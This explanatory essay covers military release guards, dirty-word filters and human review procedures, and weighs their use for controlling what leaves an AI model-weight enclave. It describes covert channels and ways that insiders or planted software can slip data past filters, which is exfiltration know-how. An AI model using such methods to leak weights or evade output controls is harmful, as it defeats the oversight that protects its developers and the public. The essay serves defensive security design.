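# High-to-low release guards and human review of data leaving classified networks, and whether they could govern what leaves a model-weight enclave

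## What a release guard does and why outbound data is hard to judge

A release guard is a device that controls whether data may pass from a more secret computer network to a less secret one. Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep Secret and Top Secret material on separate networks, but much of what those networks produce is meant for people who cannot log in to them, such as units in the field, allies and contractors. A person or a machine therefore has to decide, item by item, what may go out. An AI company faces the same decision if it keeps a model's weights (its learned numbers) on an isolated network and still has to send the model's answers to customers.

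A guard sits between two security domains. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) defines a security domain as a system or group of systems with one owner and one consistent security policy. The more trusted domain is the high side and the other is the low side, so a Secret network is the low side to a Top Secret network and the high side to the internet. If both have the same classification, the owner of the connecting system treats its own domain as high and all others as low. Guards are one type of cross-domain solution, a category that also includes systems that only display data from several domains on one screen. A release is the decision to let data move to a less secret domain, together with the transfer that follows. Security staff call it a spill when secret data reaches a system not cleared to hold it.

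### The rule against writing down, and its exceptions

The formal theory behind this arrangement dates from the 1970s. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) gave a general mathematical model of a computer system and precisely defined "security" and "compromise". Bell and LaPadula found the rule that matters most for guards a little later, when they began to distinguish reading a file from writing to one.

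In the finished model, every running program and every file, message or device carries a label made up of a level (Confidential, Secret, Top Secret) and a set of compartments, which are markings that restrict an item to people on a particular project. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, a 2005 explainer on multilevel security (systems that hold data of several secrecy levels at once), gives the two rules. A program may read an item only if the program's label dominates the item's ("no read up"), and it may write to an item only if the item's label dominates the program's ("no write down").

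Together, the two rules prevent information from moving to a lower label. Suppose a program with label *P* reads file *A* and then writes file *B*. The first rule requires *A* ≤ *P* and the second requires *P* ≤ *B*, so *A* ≤ *B*, and the contents of *A* can only end up somewhere at least as secret. The same holds for any chain of such steps.

The rule is aimed at the software that cleared people run, since the people themselves already face prison for leaking. In Cryptosmith's example, an attacker hides a macro, a small program inside a document, in a Confidential file and persuades a Top Secret user to open it. The macro runs with that user's permissions and tries to copy Top Secret files into the attacker's Confidential folder. If the user's word processor is running at Top Secret, the ban on writing down blocks the copy. If it is running at Confidential, the ban on reading up keeps the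 macro from reading the Top Secret files. No user or administrator can switch the rules off, because a macro could then switch them off too.

A system that always enforced the rules would be almost useless to its owner. A document created at Top Secret stays Top Secret even after its author has deleted every sensitive line, so such systems filled up with overclassified material. Military users had a harder problem when they wanted to turn highly classified intelligence into orders for combat units whose radios worked at Secret or below. Developers responded by installing privileged programs that bypassed the rules and downgraded data. Cryptosmith sees this as a weakness of the whole approach, because practical systems then did not rely entirely on the mechanisms that had cost so much to build and validate.

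A guard is such an exception, put in one place where people can watch it. Heckman, Schell and Reed, in *A High-assurance, Virtual Guard Architecture*, show how narrow the exception can be. Their operating system gives each program two labels, the highest level it may read and the lowest it may write. For an ordinary program the two are equal. The program that performs the release reads at High and writes at Low, and the operating system confines it to that range and to two small areas of memory. They concede that the operating system cannot assure that the release itself is safe, because it leaves that judgement to the trusted program.

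More recent theory has the same gap. In *Using Architecture to Reason About Information Security*, Chong and van der Meyden (2014) start with a policy in which information flows only from Low to High, then add filter functions that state exactly what a trusted component may pass to another part of the system. One of their worked examples is a trusted downgrader. They prove that the whole system keeps its security properties if each trusted component meets its own constraint. This result is strong where someone can write the constraint precisely, but nobody knows how to write "pass only what would not help an enemy" as a function.

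### The path of one file

Suppose an engineer on a Secret network wants to send a two-page parts list to a supplier on an unclassified network. The list includes twelve pumps, a part number and a delivery date. Guards differ in which checks they run and in what order, but a full set would go as follows.

The engineer submits the file with a request. A guard blocks all traffic by default and accepts data only from authenticated users or systems with the right to export. The guard can therefore stop the file because the engineer lacks that right, or because nobody has approved a route to the supplier's network. A supervisor may be able to stop it even earlier because, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, release is sometimes approved on the source network and not in the guard.

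The guard next checks the file against a format whitelist, which strictly defines the only file or message types that may pass. It blocks any file whose type is not on the list, and any file of a listed type that has a malformed or unexpected part. The Australian guidance treats a short list as an important part of the design, because confidence in any check falls as the data grows more complex.

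The content check examines the file's contents, usually against a dirty-word list of code names, phrases and patterns. A match blocks the transfer or sends it to a person. If the name of the engineer's project is on the list and also in the file's header, the parts list goes no further without human help. Some guards instead alter the data by removing or coarsening sensitive details. Heckman and colleagues give the example of the US census. The government may publish summary figures soon after the count, but the law keeps the raw returns closed for 72 years.

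The guard then reads the file's security label, a machine-readable statement of its secrecy level, and compares it with the level of the low side. It blocks a parts list marked Secret and should also block an unmarked one. This check depends on the binding, the cryptographic tie between a label and the exact data it describes. Without it, anyone could move an "Unclassified" label onto a Secret file. Heckman and colleagues describe a companion device that seals each network packet together with its label, so that an altered or unlabelled packet cannot enter a protected destination.

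If the machine checks cannot determine whether a file can be released, a person reads it and can refuse the release or return the file for editing. A US Department of Defense (1995) primer on multilevel security gave free-form text in email as the standard example of data that computers could not check for classification. In the strictest form of review, reliable human review, the guard makes the reviewer inspect exactly what it will send, so that no data hidden from the screen leaves with the approved text.

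In the design by Heckman and colleagues, a file passes through a sequence of small programs. Each can take data only from the one before it and hand data only to the one after, so no step can be skipped. Only the release program can cross from High to Low. After it writes its output, every step runs at the low level, where nothing treats the parts list as a secret. If a component fails before that point, the guard should fail closed and send nothing.

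Last, the guard writes an audit record. By then the parts list has already left, but the record lets a security officer trace a bad release, limit the damage and stop the next file of the same kind. The Australian guidance calls for an audit trail of every enforcement decision and every change to the guard's settings. It also lists logging and timekeeping systems among the likely targets for an attacker trying to defeat the guard indirectly.

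### Why outbound checks are harder than inbound ones

Data also moves from low to high, where the checks are instead meant to protect the receiving machine. The Department of Defense listed malicious code, forged identifiers and deliberate flooding as the threats from inbound traffic. An engineer can test what a file does to the machine, at least in part, without understanding its text, by scanning it for known attacks, opening it on a sacrificial machine or rebuilding it in a clean format.

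Inbound checking is far from solved. The virus researcher Fred Cohen showed in 1984 that a virus planted at the unclassified level of a system built on Bell and LaPadula's rules could spread quickly through every level above, because the rules let data flow upward. But a virus leaves traces, and its victims can rebuild their machines. A leaked secret cannot be made secret again, and, as Cryptosmith notes, its owner may not learn of the leak until a military or diplomatic disaster reveals it. Mistakes in outbound checking therefore produce little feedback that would help correct them.

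The deeper difficulty is that outbound checks concern meaning. The classification rules a guard has to enforce are complicated and sometimes change while it is in service. Worse, the same words reveal different things to different readers. A word filter would find no secret in the parts list, and a clerk at the supplier would see an order for pumps, but a reader who knows that only one class of submarine takes that pump, and that crews fit it only in dry dock, learns roughly when a boat will be out of the water. To judge the release correctly, a reviewer has to know the subject and guess what an adversary already knows, and the file contains neither.

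So far the engineer has been honest, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre also has to plan for insiders who mean to leak and for malicious software that came in from the low side and tries to send data back. Someone who controls the file can hide information in choices that look innocent. If a report has fifty places where two wordings would be equally natural, the pattern of choices can carry fifty bits, enough for a six-letter word, without a careful reader noticing. This is a covert channel, a path that was never meant to carry information. The Australian guidance calls the methods of hiding data in valid data "effectively unlimited" and concludes that a system handling complex data can reduce the rate of such leaks but is unlikely to end them. It adds that dirty-word filtering alone will not stop a deliberate attempt.

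### From operators to automatic guards

Before guards, staff reviewed tapes, disks and printouts by hand, downgraded them and carried them to the other system. The first guards moved this work onto a computer but kept people involved. Landwehr (1981) surveyed current projects in *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*. The US Navy and the Pentagon's research agency ARPA began funding the ACCAT Guard in the late 1970s to sanitise and filter traffic between databases. The LSI Guard of 1980 was to do the same job with a single operator. The FORSCOM Guard, built for the US Army the same year, filtered traffic between terminals and a host computer with an operator present. Landwehr rated the ACCAT and LSI guards as too incomplete to evaluate and the FORSCOM Guard as a prototype or demonstration. He also listed a planned guard for the Space Shuttle programme that would work without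 an operator.

By 1995 the Department of Defense was deploying guards as standard equipment. Its Standard WWMCCS Guard extracted Secret and less classified data from the Top Secret WWMCCS command system and passed it to Secret networks. This guard checked each transfer against established classification rules, and its traffic ranged from deployment schedules and readiness reports, which have a regular structure, to electronic mail. The Standard Mail Guard, which let Secret and Unclassified users exchange mail, relied on the sender to make sure that a message was unclassified. Automation had removed the operator there, which left the judgement to the person who knew the text best and most wanted it sent.

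Guards multiplied in this period. Military & Aerospace Electronics, in *DOD information security takes big strides but still lags behind threats*, reported that the Pentagon's programme manager was trying to set a common baseline among 58 types. The department thought a guard that could review any content without human help was a long way off, because the necessary artificial intelligence did not exist. Language models can now read free text, which reopens the question of whether such a guard is possible. But a guard also needs a known and low miss rate, the share of forbidden items it lets through, and reading text fluently does not guarantee one.

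### What a weight enclave has to let out

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the company that trained it, so the weights are what a thief would most want. A weight enclave is an isolated network zone that holds the weights and the systems that must read them. The term "enclave" was in use before it was applied to AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre defines an enclave as a security domain inside a larger one, so a compromise of the larger domain can lead to a compromise of the enclave.

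An enclave that released nothing would protect the weights but make them useless. Outside researchers need the results of evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do and whether it is safe. Engineers and security staff need logs to repair faults and spot intruders, and customers need the generated text. Releasing any of these formally violates the rule against writing down. The program that runs the model has to read the weights, so it operates at their secrecy level, and everything it writes takes that level too. Even a one-line answer to a customer is a release from the high side to the low side and needs a trusted exception. A military mail guard makes such exceptions for messages that people write, but an enclave that serves customers would have to make one for every answer the model generates.

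Views differ on what should decide a release, for armies and enclaves alike:

- Machine rules should decide, by admitting only fixed formats in which every field has a strict definition.
- A reader who knows the subject should decide, because only such a person can tell what a text gives away.
- No one person should be able to release anything, so two authorised people must approve each transfer.
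- A trusted label should decide: someone judges the data's secrecy once, binding fixes that judgement to the data, and the guard only has to read it.
- Volume should decide, through an egress cap, a fixed limit on how much data can leave in a given time whatever it contains.

The case for capping outbound data assumes that nobody can reliably judge its content. Such a cap has some precedent in early work on secure systems, where Landwehr named only two realistic measures of a system's security: how hard it is to penetrate and how fast unauthorised information can flow out of it.

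## The view that machine rules over fixed formats can decide

The case for automatic release rests on fixed message formats. If a guard accepts only a few message types, each with a known set of fields, its owner can work out in advance what every field might reveal and write a rule for it. A program can then check, rewrite or remove each field without human judgment, and it gives the same result for the same message every time.

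Brown, Marso and Savage (2002), in *Automatic information sanitizer*, made this case in a US patent application for a system that cuts secret details out of military messages on their way to less secret networks. They argue that an editor who prepares each version by hand will often finish too late, because a commander in the field may need a hostile ship's position within minutes and the people who need it may hold several different clearances. They add that human reviewers bring their own interpretations to the rules and get distracted, whereas a computer repeats a task the same way every time. They conclude that automation increases trust as well as speed.

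They also criticise earlier attempts at automation, which mostly made one yes-or-no decision about a whole message. A single protected code name could then stop a long and urgent report from reaching its readers. A system that works field by field can remove the code name and send the rest, and it can prepare a different version for each group of recipients.

Rules are also easier to inspect than people. A security officer can read a rule line by line and test it on thousands of sample messages before it handles a real one. But somebody still has to use judgement to write the rule, and a wrong rule repeats its mistake. It will release a secret in every message that contains it until someone notices, whereas a tired reviewer may let it through only once.

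### The filters, step by step

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards for computer systems from the US standards agency NIST, publicly specifies these checks. Its control AC-4 covers the flow of information between systems, and most of that control's numbered enhancements, from AC-4(3) to AC-4(32), concern cross-domain guards. Each enhancement names a kind of check and leaves blanks for the owner to fill in, such as which formats to admit or which words to search for. A guard can therefore include every check and still release secrets because someone filled in the blanks badly.

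The first rule is a format whitelist. Under AC-4(12), a guard may not identify a file by its name alone, since anyone can rename a file. It looks for the file type's signature bytes, then checks the content's syntax and meaning against the type's specification. A date field containing 31 February, for example, passes the syntax check but fails the check on meaning. AC-4(14) calls for "fully enumerated formats", which restrict the structure and content of a message.

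Under AC-4(13), the guard then splits the file into the parts that need different rules, such as the source, the destination, the classification and any attachments, and submits each part to the checks that apply to it. Files can be nested, as when a message carries a compressed archive that holds a document with a picture in it. AC-4(5) therefore directs owners to prohibit nesting deeper than their inspection tools can follow. Encryption is harder to handle because a filter cannot read encrypted data. The remedies in AC-4(4) include decrypting the data, blocking it and ending the session, and the control treats any encoding that the filters do not recognise as encryption.

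Each part now goes through schema and range checks. A schema is a machine-readable definition of which fields must appear and what each may hold. AC-4(8) and AC-4(14) give the usual limits, including maximum file and field lengths, permitted characters, lists of allowed values and numerical ranges. These checks protect secrets as well as the receiving machine. A compass course field that accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 359 cannot hold a spy's name, although a determined insider could still use the choice of number as a code.

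Next the guard removes or blurs the fields that the low side may not see. AC-4(23) lists masking, permutation, alteration, removal and redaction as ways to do this. Brown and colleagues describe a working set of rules that each pair a condition with an action. If the condition holds, the system can delete a field, round its value, replace it, add a new field or shift a number by a set amount. It can also delete all free text or send the message to an operator. One action names the fields to keep and deletes every other field. This is the safest form, because it also removes any field newly added to the format that nobody has considered.

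Under AC-4(24), the guard parses the incoming data into an internal standard form and writes a new file from it instead of forwarding the original. The new file contains only what the guard wrote, so bytes after the official end of the file, comments, odd spacing and unused fields all disappear. NIST rates this among the most effective ways to stop attacks and "large classes of data exfiltration". It does not stop all exfiltration, because a message hidden in the permitted values survives the rewriting. Isode, which sells military messaging software, applies the same idea just before the guard. Its gateway converts messages from several standard formats into a single constrained form of XML, a text format with labelled fields.

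If a check fails, the owner's policy under AC-4(8) determines whether the guard blocks the data, strips or modifies it, or quarantines it. AC-4(31) forbids sending failed content to the receiving domain. AC-4(26) calls for an audit record of every filter's action and result for each message, so that staff can see why a message was changed or stopped and confirm that the right filters ran.

### How a dirty-word list works

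A dirty-word search is the only one of these filters that checks language. Its word list may include site-specific terms as well as code names. Under AC-4(11), privileged administrators maintain the list to match the owner's policy. The list is itself sensitive because it collects the names the owner most wants to hide.

Suppose a project has the code name GREY LANTERN. The guard first extracts all the text in the message, including headers and metadata, which AC-4(19) also requires it to filter. It then converts the text to one case and one kind of spacing, so that "grey-lantern" and "Grey  Lantern" both match the entry. It breaks the text into words and short phrases and compares them with the list. Brown and colleagues designed their parser to split messages this finely, down to single words.

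Searching only for exact words misses too much, so operators also search for patterns. If the project's sensors have names such as K-7 and K-12, a pattern of "K", a hyphen and any number will match them all, including the names of future sensors. Brown and colleagues support such patterns with wildcards, symbols that stand for any characters.

Patterns and short words also stop harmless messages. An entry for LANTERN alone would block an order for camping equipment. Operators can reduce false alarms with context rules, which combine several conditions. A rule might stop LANTERN only when the message also names a naval unit, or only when the word appears outside the equipment field. Every added condition could also let a real secret through, for instance in a message that mentions the project but no unit.

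When a message matches an entry on the word list, the guard can block it, send it to a person, quarantine it, or delete the matching word. Deleting the word lets the rest of the message through, but the rest can still reveal the secret. If the guard deletes the code name from "the GREY LANTERN array off the northern cape heard her at dawn", the reader still learns that an array lies off the northern cape. The search can also miss the secret entirely. For example, "our listening gear near the cape" matches no entry. Adding entries does not solve this, since one fact can be worded in too many ways to list.

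### Why one line of filters, and why duplicates

AC-4(28) calls for a linear pipeline, in which each filter passes its output to the next. According to NIST, this ensures that data passes through every filter, whereas a guard that runs several filters in parallel on the same type of data may let one be bypassed or never started.

A guard that runs its filters in parallel needs one program to send each file to the right filters and another to collect the verdicts. If someone builds a file that is valid as both a picture and an archive, the first program might send it only to the picture filter, and the archive would leave unchecked. If a word-search filter crashes and returns nothing, a badly written collecting program could treat the lack of an objection as approval. When filters run in series, a crashed filter passes nothing on, so the release program has nothing to send.

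The line works only if data cannot skip a filter, so NIST wants the operating system's access controls to enforce the order, much as in the chain of small programs that Heckman and colleagues designed. AC-4(29) adds an orchestration engine, a program that starts the filters in the correct order and confirms that each one finished without an error. When data moves between pipelines, AC-4(32) requires the program that transfers it to confirm that the content has passed its filters, and to do no filtering itself. NIST wants this program to be as simple as possible so that people can be confident it works correctly.

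AC-4(27) calls for redundant, independent filters for each data type. Filters are independent if they use different code and different supporting libraries. NIST's example is two JPEG filters that use libraries from different vendors. Two copies of the same program would have the same bugs, so a file that got past one would get past the other.

A second filter helps more when its failures are unrelated to the first's. Suppose each filter misses one forbidden file in a hundred. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same file about once in ten thousand. If a tenth of each filter's misses come from a shared fault, both miss about one file in a thousand, roughly ten times as many. The filters should run one after the other, because running them side by side could again let a file bypass one of them.

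Using different code to edit and check a message does not protect against a mistake in the policy, however. In the system that Brown and colleagues describe, one program edits the message and a separate guard program checks the result against its own "release constraint rules". The guard catches a rounding rule that failed to run. But operators write both sets of rules from the same security guidance, so if the guidance wrongly treats a field as harmless, the editing program keeps the field and the guard approves it.

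### A ship's position, before and after

Suppose a Top Secret intelligence network tracks a cargo ship and has to share the ship's position with warships that work at Secret. The message below is invented, but the rules use the kinds of action that Brown and colleagues list.

| Field | Before release | Rule | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message type | SHIP POSITION | Must match the one listed type; keep | SHIP POSITION |
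| Marking | TOP SECRET | Must match the sending network; replace after all other rules succeed | SECRET |
| Serial number | 4417 | Digits only; replace with a separate count for this destination | 212 |
| Track number | T0381 | Letter T and four digits; keep | T0381 |
| Time (UTC) | 14:37:22 | Must be a valid time; round down to ten minutes | 14:30 |
| Latitude | 36.4172 N | 0 to 90; round to one decimal place | 36.4 N |
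| Longitude | 18.9336 E | 0 to 180; round to one decimal place | 18.9 E |
| Course | 112 | Whole number, 0 to 359; round to the nearest ten | 110 |
| Speed (knots) | 14.3 | 0 to 60; round to a whole number | 14 |
| Source | SENSOR K-7 | Delete the field | none |
| Remarks | Same ship K-7 heard on Monday | Free text; delete the field | none |

Hiding which sensor found the ship requires deleting both the source field and the remarks, because the remarks repeat the sensor's name. The word search would catch "K-7" in the remarks but miss a phrase such as "heard again from the usual place".

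Rounding a ship's position hides how precise the sensor is. Latitude given to four decimal places has a step of about 11 metres, and an adversary who saw such a figure would know that somebody can track ships that precisely. One decimal place gives a step of six nautical miles in latitude and, at this latitude, slightly less than five in longitude, so the released point lies less than four nautical miles from the recorded one. A warship's captain still learns which part of the sea to search.

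Even the serial number would give something away, because a reader who received messages 4417, 4420 and 4431 could count how many reports the intelligence network had held back. Numbering messages separately for each destination removes the gaps.

After applying these rules, the editing program writes a new message. The guard program then reads the new message from the beginning and checks that it has the right layout and marking, has no source or remarks field, and gives each coordinate to one decimal place. If the incoming longitude had been "18.9336 E K7", the extra characters would have failed the format check and the message would have gone to an error queue.

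These rules can still release a secret, because the existence of the message may be revealing. If the ship had switched off its transponder and was sailing at night far from land, a reader might conclude that only an undersea sensor could have found it. Brown and colleagues allow for rules that delete any contact inside a chosen sea area, which would solve the problem if someone had thought of that area beforehand. The machine applies such rules reliably, but it cannot detect when a needed rule is missing.

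### What working rule engines do

Radiant Mercury, a US Navy system, has done this kind of work on a large scale. According to the US Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015), it sanitises, downgrades and guards formatted data and translates it between message formats. The programme aimed to provide this service at more than 420 sites worldwide. Its customers included an Air Force early-warning programme, the Army's Blue Force Tracking programme and the Missile Defense Agency. Lockheed Martin won two five-year contracts to support the system, with a combined ceiling of $90 million, according to Shephard Media's *US Navy awards Radiant Mercury support contract*.

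The patent application by Brown and colleagues probably describes Radiant Mercury or a closely related system, though it does not mention Radiant Mercury by name. A central part of their system is the Message Analysis and Generation module, or MAG. The US Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012) lists a Message Analysis Generator, also abbreviated to MAG, as part of Radiant Mercury. The inventors also lived in suburbs of Denver, where Lockheed Martin did its development work for the Navy.

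The MAG module reads the definition of each message format from a table outside the program. Staff can normally support a new format by adding an entry to the table, which avoids much of the delay of recompiling the software. The module breaks a message into sections, lines and fields, as far down as the rules require, and labels each value for the editing program. The editing program applies the rules common to everything from that source, then copies the message for each group of recipients with the same access rights and applies that group's own rules. Two people must agree on the sequence of rules before it goes live. After that, the system handles messages without an operator unless a rule sends one to a person.

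A current commercial guard takes a more general approach. Everfox's *Data Guard v4.0.0.2 Security Target* (2026), which sets out the vendor's claims for independent evaluators, describes software that moves structured data between networks. One component receives the network traffic and extracts the data. A second tests the data against rules written in Lua, a small programming language, and can examine individual bytes or run several filters in a chain. A third sends the data to its destination if it passes. No data moves until an administrator has defined the service, the filter and the flow. The guard drops replies from the destination unless the Lua file includes rules for them.

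Rules written in Lua can express almost any check, including ones that a fixed menu of actions would not allow, but they are harder to review. A security officer with no programming experience can read "round latitude to one decimal place" in a table, but may not spot a mistake in two hundred lines of code. Everfox also describes only two outcomes for data, pass and drop. Unless the administrator's script does more, this is the all-or-nothing treatment that Brown and colleagues wanted to replace.

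The security target covers how the guard enforces its rules, but the customer is responsible for the rules themselves. Everfox excludes from the evaluated configuration the plug-ins for XML and JSON, two common formats for structured text, and the plug-in from Glasswall, a company whose software rebuilds documents. Everfox also assumes that outside attackers have little skill, few resources and low motivation, and that administrators are not hostile. These assumptions fit poorly with the main fear on the high side, a skilled insider or planted software that composes messages to satisfy the rules. A single administrator with write access can also import a new rule file, whereas the system Brown and colleagues describe requires a second person to approve a change.

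The US Air Force has tried to make such systems quicker to change. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR* (2021), a promotional fact sheet, describes a rules-based system that moves data in both directions between several domains at once. Its modular structure is meant to let staff add and reconfigure inspection and sanitisation functions quickly. Faster reconfiguration lets a guard admit more formats, but someone must still work out what the fields in each new format can reveal.

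### From fixed fields to free text

Brown and colleagues make their strongest claims for their method where message formats are well defined, people understand the rules that make each field secret, and the system can delete any free text. The ship message meets all three conditions. Its complete definition would fit on a page, and the warships don't need its free-text remarks.

An office document does not meet these conditions. A two-page report from a modern word processor is a compressed archive that may contain dozens of separate parts, including the text, fonts, pictures, the author's name, reviewers' comments and earlier wording kept by change tracking. A chart with three bars may have a spreadsheet with hundreds of rows behind it. A guard can still split up such a file, delete the comments and the spreadsheet, limit how deeply files are nested and rebuild what remains as a plain document.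 But the format's specification runs to thousands of pages, so few people can be sure that their filter covers all of it. Following NIST's call for independent duplicate filters also becomes expensive, because the owner needs two unrelated programs that both understand the whole format.

A guard can check an image file thoroughly without judging the picture itself. Brown and colleagues extended their system to images in a standard military format, whose files could exceed two gigabytes and would not fit in the memory of many tactical computers. Their program applies its rules to the readable data, such as labels and numbers, and leaves what they call the "inscrutable" image components on disk. The guard can then release the picture based on the text attached to it. In 2012 the US Navy accordingly specified that Radiant Mercury could process imagery, and files with little or no fixed format,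 only with the help of a reliable human reviewer.

Free text is the hardest case for rules. NIST defines unstructured data partly as data whose structure does not help anyone write rules about how sensitive its information is. A schema can check only the length and characters of a paragraph of English, so it passes sensitive sentences along with harmless ones. Rebuilding the file produces a clean copy with the same sentences. Rounding works on a latitude but has no obvious equivalent for "about a day's sail from the strait". Of all the filters, only the word search still examines the content.

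Data leaving a weight enclave also ranges from tables of test scores, as rigidly formatted as the ship message, to free-text answers. A language model used as the filter could catch a paraphrase that a word list would miss. But nobody could read its criteria line by line or be sure that it would classify a reworded sentence the same way, so the owner would lose much of what made rules attractive.

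Brown and colleagues avoid the problem by deleting free text, which works only when the recipient doesn't need it. In an email or an intelligence assessment, the text is the whole message. For such cases, NIST allows human review to replace or supplement the filters. Radiant Mercury also kept a separate route for unformatted data, which the US Navy called the Information Review Process.

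## The view that a reader who knows the subject must decide

Because a word list is not enough to judge some sentences, supporters of mandatory human review conclude that whoever approves a release must understand the subject and know which facts about it are secret.

A security classification guide lists those facts for one programme, with the level of each. Suppose the guide for an underwater vehicle makes the vehicle's existence Unclassified and its maximum operating depth Secret. An engineer wants to send a steel supplier a test report, which records that the hull plates held at 61 bar. The report never mentions depth, so a word list would not flag it. A reviewer who knows the programme also knows that the shipyard tests hulls at one and a half times their working pressure, and that pressure in the sea rises by about one bar every ten metres. She works out an operating depth of about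 400 metres and stops the report. She would release an email about the maximum depth of the harbour, even though the word list would flag it.

She can also repair the report by changing "held at 61 bar" to "passed the specified test", which still tells the supplier that its steel was good enough. A rule that deleted every pressure figure would also protect the depth, but it would spoil the yard's reports on hoses and air tanks.

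This argument is strong for prose and technical reports, but it gives little reason to make an expert read thousands of ship positions a day. US defence contractors still had to review everything they released, because their computers could not separate the easy cases from the hard ones.

### Trusted download, step by step

The US Defense Security Service's *Trusted Download* gives a detailed public account of such a review. The agency wrote it for companies that hold classified information, and it applied the February 2006 edition of the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM), the government's security rulebook for those companies. Almost none of their systems could distinguish information by its content, so even a lunch menu typed on a Secret computer counted as Secret. Trusted download was the procedure for releasing such material at its true classification level.

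A "knowledgeable user" had to carry out the review. The agency defined this person as an expert in the data who knew every relevant classification guide in depth and could do the full review. A security manager or officer also had to train the user in how files can leak data. A job title or a high clearance was not enough.

The agency authorised five file formats: plain text, HTML (the format of web pages) and three image formats, JPEG, BMP and GIF. A company could use another format or procedure only if its government customer accepted the extra risk in writing. On a Windows computer, the user then worked through these steps:

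1. Take a factory-new disk, and create an empty folder on the classified computer to hold the files for release. The empty folder makes it less likely that a stray file goes along with them.
2. Convert each file to one of the five formats, then read it. Slides and drawings go in the opposite order, because conversion merges their layers into one flat picture that nobody can edit afterwards.
3. Read every file in full, in a program that displays all of its contents.
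4. Check that no file name reveals anything secret.
5. Copy the files with a standard command and write-protect the disk at once.
6. List the contents of the disk to confirm that it holds only the intended files, and compare each copy with its original.
7. Put the correct classification label on the disk, and record what data left, who was involved and when.

The user also had to check that the files on the disk were not more secret together than separately, which a reviewer cannot tell from any single file.

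The third step took the most work. For a slide presentation, the user opened the headers, footers, notes and master slides, which hold the design shared by all the others. She then separated every grouped picture into its parts and pressed the tab key to move from one object to the next. If the program outlined an object she could not see, she had to move it, bring it forward, change its colour or delete it. For a text file too large for a simple editor, she opened it in Microsoft Word and displayed hidden text and tracked changes. She also checked the file's properties, comments and footnotes, and deleted embedded objects such as a spreadsheet inside a report. GIFs needed care because they can contain several images in sequence, and one common viewer showed only some of them.

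Very little of this procedure requires knowledge of submarines or radar. It is meant to let the expert see the whole file, and an excellent engineer who had never heard of tracked changes would have been a poor reviewer. The last steps also have a gap, because comparing the copy with the original detects changes made during copying but not mistakes made earlier, when the user converted the reviewed slides into pictures.

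Older versions of Windows and the Macintosh system could leak classified data that no reader would have found by reading the file. Computers store files in fixed-size blocks, and the last block is rarely full. Those systems could fill the leftover part, known as slack space, with random bytes from memory, including classified ones. A file containing a harmless sentence could therefore carry a fragment of a secret report to the new disk. The agency required an approved copying tool or procedure for these systems.

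### What nobody can read stays inside

The agency also needed a rule for data that its experts could not understand. In the Unix version of the procedure, the user inspects text files with software that displays their entire contents, such as a hex editor, which shows the raw bytes. The user must assume that any unintelligible data has the same classification as the system. The same rule applies to binary databases, compressed archives and executable programs, because determining their sensitivity generally requires intensive technical analysis. The user can unpack an archive, or export a database as text, and then review the result.

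The Windows instructions did not allow executables to leave. A programmer who wanted to release a program had to submit its source code and rebuild the program on the less secret computer. The Unix instructions allowed one exception. If a classification guide made the source code secret but the finished program unclassified, the user could release the program after examining it in a hex editor. That examination might find a stray name or file path but could hardly show what the program does, so the exception relies much more on the guide than on the user's judgment.

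A file of model weights is clearly unintelligible data, since it consists of billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. An enclave that adopted the presumption would hold the file back without having to recognise it as weights. It would also hold back the numbers if they were written out as plain text, because the test is whether the reviewer understands the content. The presumption fails if a thief hides the numbers inside something the reviewer does understand.

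The Defense Security Service had doubts even about its own five formats, warning that some programs did things with files "that even the vendor cannot explain". It concluded that the only "SAFE" way to remove unclassified information from a classified system was to print it, have a knowledgeable user review the paper, and scan the paper into the other system. No file passes between the two computers, so comments, earlier drafts and slack space stay behind unless someone prints them, and the recipient gets an image of the same marks the reviewer read. However, a spreadsheet arrives without its formulas, and staff have to handle every page twice.

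### One fifth of a printout, all of a file

The agency required the user to review files on disks or tapes in full, and the instructions expressly ruled out random samples. For "large products in human-readable form", the review had to cover at least 20% of the output.

The standard for printouts is probably lower because a printed page has no hidden layers, so a sample can show whether a long printout is marked correctly. The NISPOM of the time allowed random or representative sampling for this purpose, with government approval, when the volume was large. But a sample is much more likely to catch a mistake that runs through a whole document than one that occurs once. If a 500-page printout contains a secret on a single page and the reviewer reads 100 pages chosen at random, she has a 20% chance of reading that page. Her chance of seeing the secret at least once rises to about 49% if it appears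 on three pages and about 90% if it appears on ten.

These figures are based on a random choice of pages, which the 20% rule did not require. A reviewer who read only the first hundred pages would miss everything after that. The rule also did not define how long a "large" product was. The rule fits badly with the agency's praise of printing, because someone could print a long report, read a fifth of it and scan the rest unread, and still have used the method the agency called safe.

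### What has changed since 2006

Trusted download had been renamed assured file transfer by June 2018, when the Defense Security Service's *DSS Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2018) included an appendix of assured file transfer procedures. The Defense Security Service later became part of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, or DCSA. DCSA's *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2020) keeps the five formats and most of the old steps but divides the work differently.

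| | Trusted download (2006 rules) | Assured file transfer (2020 manual) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews and copies | One knowledgeable user | A subject matter expert is responsible for the review; a data transfer agent makes the transfer |
| People present | No set number | Two authorised people throughout |
| Large printed products | Review at least 20% | No percentage in the transfer procedures |
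| Printing | The only "SAFE" method | Allowed after expert review, but not counted as a file transfer |
| Other formats or procedures | Customer accepts the risk in writing | The official who authorises the system approves them after a rigorous review |
| Software tools | Manual steps | Automated review tool recommended in place of a manual checklist |
| Record | Data, people and date | Also the requester, file name and format, source, destination, number of copies and reason for the transfer |

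A data transfer agent is a trained person whom the company appoints in writing to move files on or off its classified systems. DCSA requires one for every transfer and tells companies to keep the number of agents small. On DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form*, a manager signs a promise to order transfers to unclassified systems only when absolutely necessary, the agent accepts responsibility for following the procedure, and a security officer certifies that the agent has shown extensive knowledge of the classification guides. A filter can log its reason for passing a file, but the company can question only an agent about a doubtful case and can withdraw that agent's appointment.

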